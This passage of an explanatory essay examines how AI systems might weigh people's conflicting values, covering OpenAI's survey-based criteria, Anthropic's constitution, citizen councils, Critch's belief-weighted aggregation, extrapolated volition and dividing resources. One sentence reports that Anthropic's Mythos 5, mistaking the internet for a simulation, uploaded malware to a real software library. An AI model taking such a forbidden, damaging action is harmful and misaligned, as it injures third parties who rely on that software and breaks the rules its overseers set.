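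Researchers and a language model each looked for patterns in the disagreements and proposed changes to the document. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The reviewers considered risks that the survey hadn't covered, such as large-scale political manipulation, and did not check the final proposals with the participants. OpenAI announced the changes before they took effect, so its account includes no measurements of their effect on a model.

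In January 2026 OpenAI published more data from the same participants. They had also rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10, and could write criteria of their own (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026, *CoVal*). These ratings show how much people care, which the flag ballots did not.

In the full version of the data, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. The fourth root of 16 is 2, so a criterion that sixteen people rate at 5 on average has a weight of 10. Participants also wrote criteria that nobody else saw, so only their author rated them. If the author rates one at 10, its weight is also 10, and that one person counts for as much as the sixteen moderate supporters together.

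A shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria with the highest average ratings. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, it keeps a criterion about gender equality but drops one about including relevant Islamic context and another about sticking to economics. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives". In a follow-up with 982 people, raters preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60 per cent of the time. The team used the criteria to score existing models, not to train a new one.

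*Beyond Preferences* (2026) suggests a way to find general principles without a vote. A computer represents each person's statement as a point in space, with similar statements close together, and favours the most central ones as a rough substitute for consensus. But a statement can be central because many people wrote similar statements, even if others would have voted against it. A minority's unusual demand is likely to be near the edge.

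### Who writes the constitution

Anthropic published a much longer constitution in January 2026. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) presents it as the company's vision of Claude's values and behaviour. According to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), more than a dozen outsiders reviewed it, including a California judge and a Vatican official. Another reviewer, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, noted that Anthropic doesn't claim it is a constitution in the legal sense, "flowing from the governed". Microsoft published a code of conduct for its models in September 2026.

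A company could weigh everybody's interests equally without letting anybody vote, as Bentham's impartial being did. But a company has customers and investors to please, and outsiders can't easily check what weights it used. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* points out that Anthropic's constitution places the company above its customers in deciding whose instructions Claude should follow. It also argues that such a thorough document makes questions look settled when the public should still be debating them.

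A model may also break its principles, whoever wrote them. The Harvard Gazette reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 mistook the internet for a simulation and uploaded malware to a real software library, arguably violating one of the constitution's absolute rules.

To give the public more control, Frazier (2026) proposes in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* that a hundred randomly selected American citizens spend three months learning about AI. They would then choose three constitutions from those submitted by companies, researchers and petitions with at least 100,000 signatures. Their choices would stand for two years, and only companies whose models followed one of them could win federal contracts.

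Random selection gives people equal chances of influence, as the coin gave Ana and Ben equal chances of a kidney. But with a purely random draw, a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population would have nobody on the council 37 per cent of the time. Frazier wants the council to be representative, which would help larger groups more than very small ones. Choosing three constitutions also leaves some room for differences, because two government offices could use models with different principles, although only one model can run the dams.

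### When people disagree about the facts

Besides wanting different things from the river, the farmers and the anglers may disagree about how much rain will fall or whether the salmon will survive another dry summer. In Harsanyi's theorem, everyone agrees about the probabilities. The AI researcher Andrew Critch found in 2017 that fixed weights no longer work when people's probabilities differ.

Suppose Alice wants the AI to preserve a valley and Bob wants it to flood the valley for a reservoir. Each would gain 10 from getting their way and nothing otherwise. Before the AI decides, it will see a coin land. Alice thinks the chance of heads is 0.8, and Bob thinks it is 0.4. They have already shared their reasons and still disagree.

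If the AI ignores this coin and picks a winner with a fair lottery, Alice and Bob both expect to gain 5. If it instead preserves the valley after heads and floods it after tails, Alice expects 0.8 × 10 = 8, and Bob expects 0.6 × 10 = 6. Both prefer the second policy, because each gets their way on the result they think more likely.

Critch's result concerns policies that are efficient in this sense, so that no other policy would be better for somebody and worse for nobody, with each person judging by their own beliefs. Because the AI can use lotteries, every efficient policy maximises a weighted sum of what people expect to get. With initial weights wA and wB, that sum is

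wA × [PA(heads) × UA(heads) + PA(tails) × UA(tails)] + wB × [PB(heads) × UB(heads) + PB(tails) × UB(tails)]

where PA(heads) is the chance Alice gives to heads, and UA(heads) is her welfare from what the AI does after heads. What the AI does after heads affects only the two heads terms, so it should then maximise

wA × PA(heads) × UA(heads) + wB × PB(heads) × UB(heads)

Each person's old weight is now multiplied by the probability they gave to what happened. If the AI starts with equal weights, it should use these:

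| | Alice's weight | Bob's weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| After heads | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 to 1 |
| After tails | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 to 3 |

These shifts compound. Suppose the AI sees ten heads and ten tails, and neither Alice nor Bob changes their mind about the odds. Each pair of one head and one tail multiplies Alice's weight relative to Bob's by 2 × 1/3, so after twenty tosses Bob counts for about 58 times as much as she does. Admitting that you may be wrong gives some protection. If Alice had given one chance in ten to the possibility that Bob was right about the coin, her weight could never have fallen below a tenth of his.

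Alice and Bob each counted for one when the AI adopted the policy, and both preferred it to a fair lottery. If the coin lands tails, Alice is in much the same position as Ben after he loses the toss for the kidney. But the policy breaks Mill's rule after the toss. Suppose the reservoir is worth 15 to Bob and the valley is still worth 10 to Alice. If the coin lands heads, the AI compares 2 × 10 with 1 × 15 and preserves the valley, although Bob would gain more from the reservoir than Alice would lose.

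The bet can also leave both of them worse off on average. Suppose they are instead dividing 100 units of water, and each person's welfare is the square root of their share. With Critch's weights, the AI gives Alice 80 units and Bob 20 after heads, and Alice 10 and Bob 90 after tails. Alice expects a welfare of 7.79 and Bob expects 7.48, so both prefer this to an equal split, which gives each 7.07. But if the coin is fair, Alice averages 6.05 and Bob 6.98.

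Economists have long worried about agreements of this kind. In 2004 Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler described two men who both want to duel because each expects to win. They argued that unanimous preferences should bind society only when people also agree about the relevant probabilities. On their approach, society averages people's beliefs and keeps the weights on their welfare fixed. An AI following this approach would put the chance of heads at 0.6 if it gave both beliefs equal weight. It would divide the water equally however the coin landed.

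Critch's policy has more appeal when people can refuse to take part. If Alice and Bob are deciding whether to build an AI together, each will compare it with the alternatives using their own beliefs, and they may both refuse if the AI ignores those beliefs. But people living along a river can't simply leave. If someone who distrusts official flood forecasts keeps predicting dry winters, an AI following Critch's policy would give her welfare less weight each time her street floods. That seems a poor way to treat an honest mistake, so a public system has good reason to keep people's weights equal and use the best available forecast.

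### What people would agree on after reflection

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed that a very powerful AI should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". This is what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The AI would work out how everyone's wishes would develop under these conditions and act on the wishes that agreed. Yudkowsky hoped that most disagreements would disappear if people understood more.

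If this worked, Alice and Bob would know the same facts, so there would be no need to bet on the coin. The proposal starts from every living person, partly so that nobody has a reason to fight over whose values are included. Animals would count only if people cared about them after reflection, whereas Bentham counted animal suffering directly.

People might still disagree. A farmer and an angler who know everything about the river may want different things from it, just as two people who know both flags well may prefer different ones. Yudkowsky's answer was that the AI should act only where people's wishes cohere, and that stopping it from doing something should take less agreement than making it act.

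That is sensible for an AI that might otherwise remake the world, but it doesn't help much with the dams. Leaving the gates alone also favours somebody, and the salmon may die while the AI waits for agreement. It is also hard to see how anyone could check a claim about what we would want if we were wiser. The proposal relies on people eventually wanting the same thing, rather than on the good being divisible.

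### Fair treatment of claims

The philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling assume that people will go on disagreeing. In "A Matter of Principle?" (2025) they argued that an AI should follow principles that come from a fair process and that people with different values can see as justified. Doing what the user intends isn't enough, because other people may also have claims on how the system behaves. In an earlier article, which Huang and colleagues quote, Gabriel had said that the task is to find principles that "are widely held to be fair", not to discover the true moral theory and program it into a machine.

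In one such process, people choose principles without knowing their own position. The people along the river would choose rules for the dams without knowing whether they farmed or fished. In experiments published in 2023, Laura Weidinger, Gabriel and others had participants choose an AI assistant for a group whose members had unequal chances of doing well. Those who didn't know their own position were more likely to choose an assistant that helped the worst-off member. Harsanyi used a similar idea to defend maximising the average, so the method doesn't settle which principle people should choose.

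People may also disagree about which process is fair. A majority vote, group-aware consensus and a choice made without knowing one's position could each produce different rules for the river. Gabriel and Keeling's supporters can reply that people often accept a procedure even when they dislike the result, as most New Zealanders accepted the vote on their flag. The reply is weaker when the same people keep losing or when a decision is permanent. Unlike the choice of flag, a rule that let the anglers' salmon die out couldn't be undone by a later vote.

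The proposal gives people a share in the process but not necessarily in the outcome, so it doesn't assume that the good can be divided. The anglers may get a fair hearing and still lose the whole river. When a good can be divided, though, a fair process might lead to dividing it.

### Dividing resources among views

Another approach is to give each group control over part of the resource. Suppose the river has two branches. The anglers value getting their way on the northern branch at 90 and on the southern branch at 10, and the farmers value the reverse. If the groups toss a coin for both branches, each has an expected value of 50. If the AI follows the anglers' wishes in the north and the farmers' in the south, each gets 90.

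This assumes that the good can be divided. It works well when people care most about different places or decisions, and it doesn't require anyone to agree about what is valuable or to compare the groups' welfare. Somebody still has to set the shares. If every view gets the same share, a view held by ten people gets as much as one held by ten million. To count each person for one, we could give everybody an equal share and let people pool their shares, as in the city budget.

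But people also care about what others do with their shares. If the anglers think it is wrong to kill salmon anywhere, control of the northern branch won't satisfy them. The salmon's survival, like the relief of a famine, would be a public good for everyone who wants it.

The groups can trade. The farmers might leave the southern gates open for a month each spring if the anglers gave them some water from the north. The philosopher Toby Ord called such bargains "moral trade" in 2015 and pointed out that they can leave both sides better off by their own standards. But trade also creates a reason to make threats. The farmers could announce a plan to drain the southern branch, which they would never otherwise have considered, so that the anglers would offer them something to drop it. In 2025 William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse warned that such threats could destroy much of what people would gain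 from compromise.

Some decisions involve a good that can't be divided among the people affected. If an AI controlled a system for cooling the planet, it couldn't give farmers in Canada a warmer climate without changing the weather elsewhere. It could still pay the people who would have preferred a different temperature, but someone would have to judge how much the difference was worth to each of them, or let them bargain over the amount.
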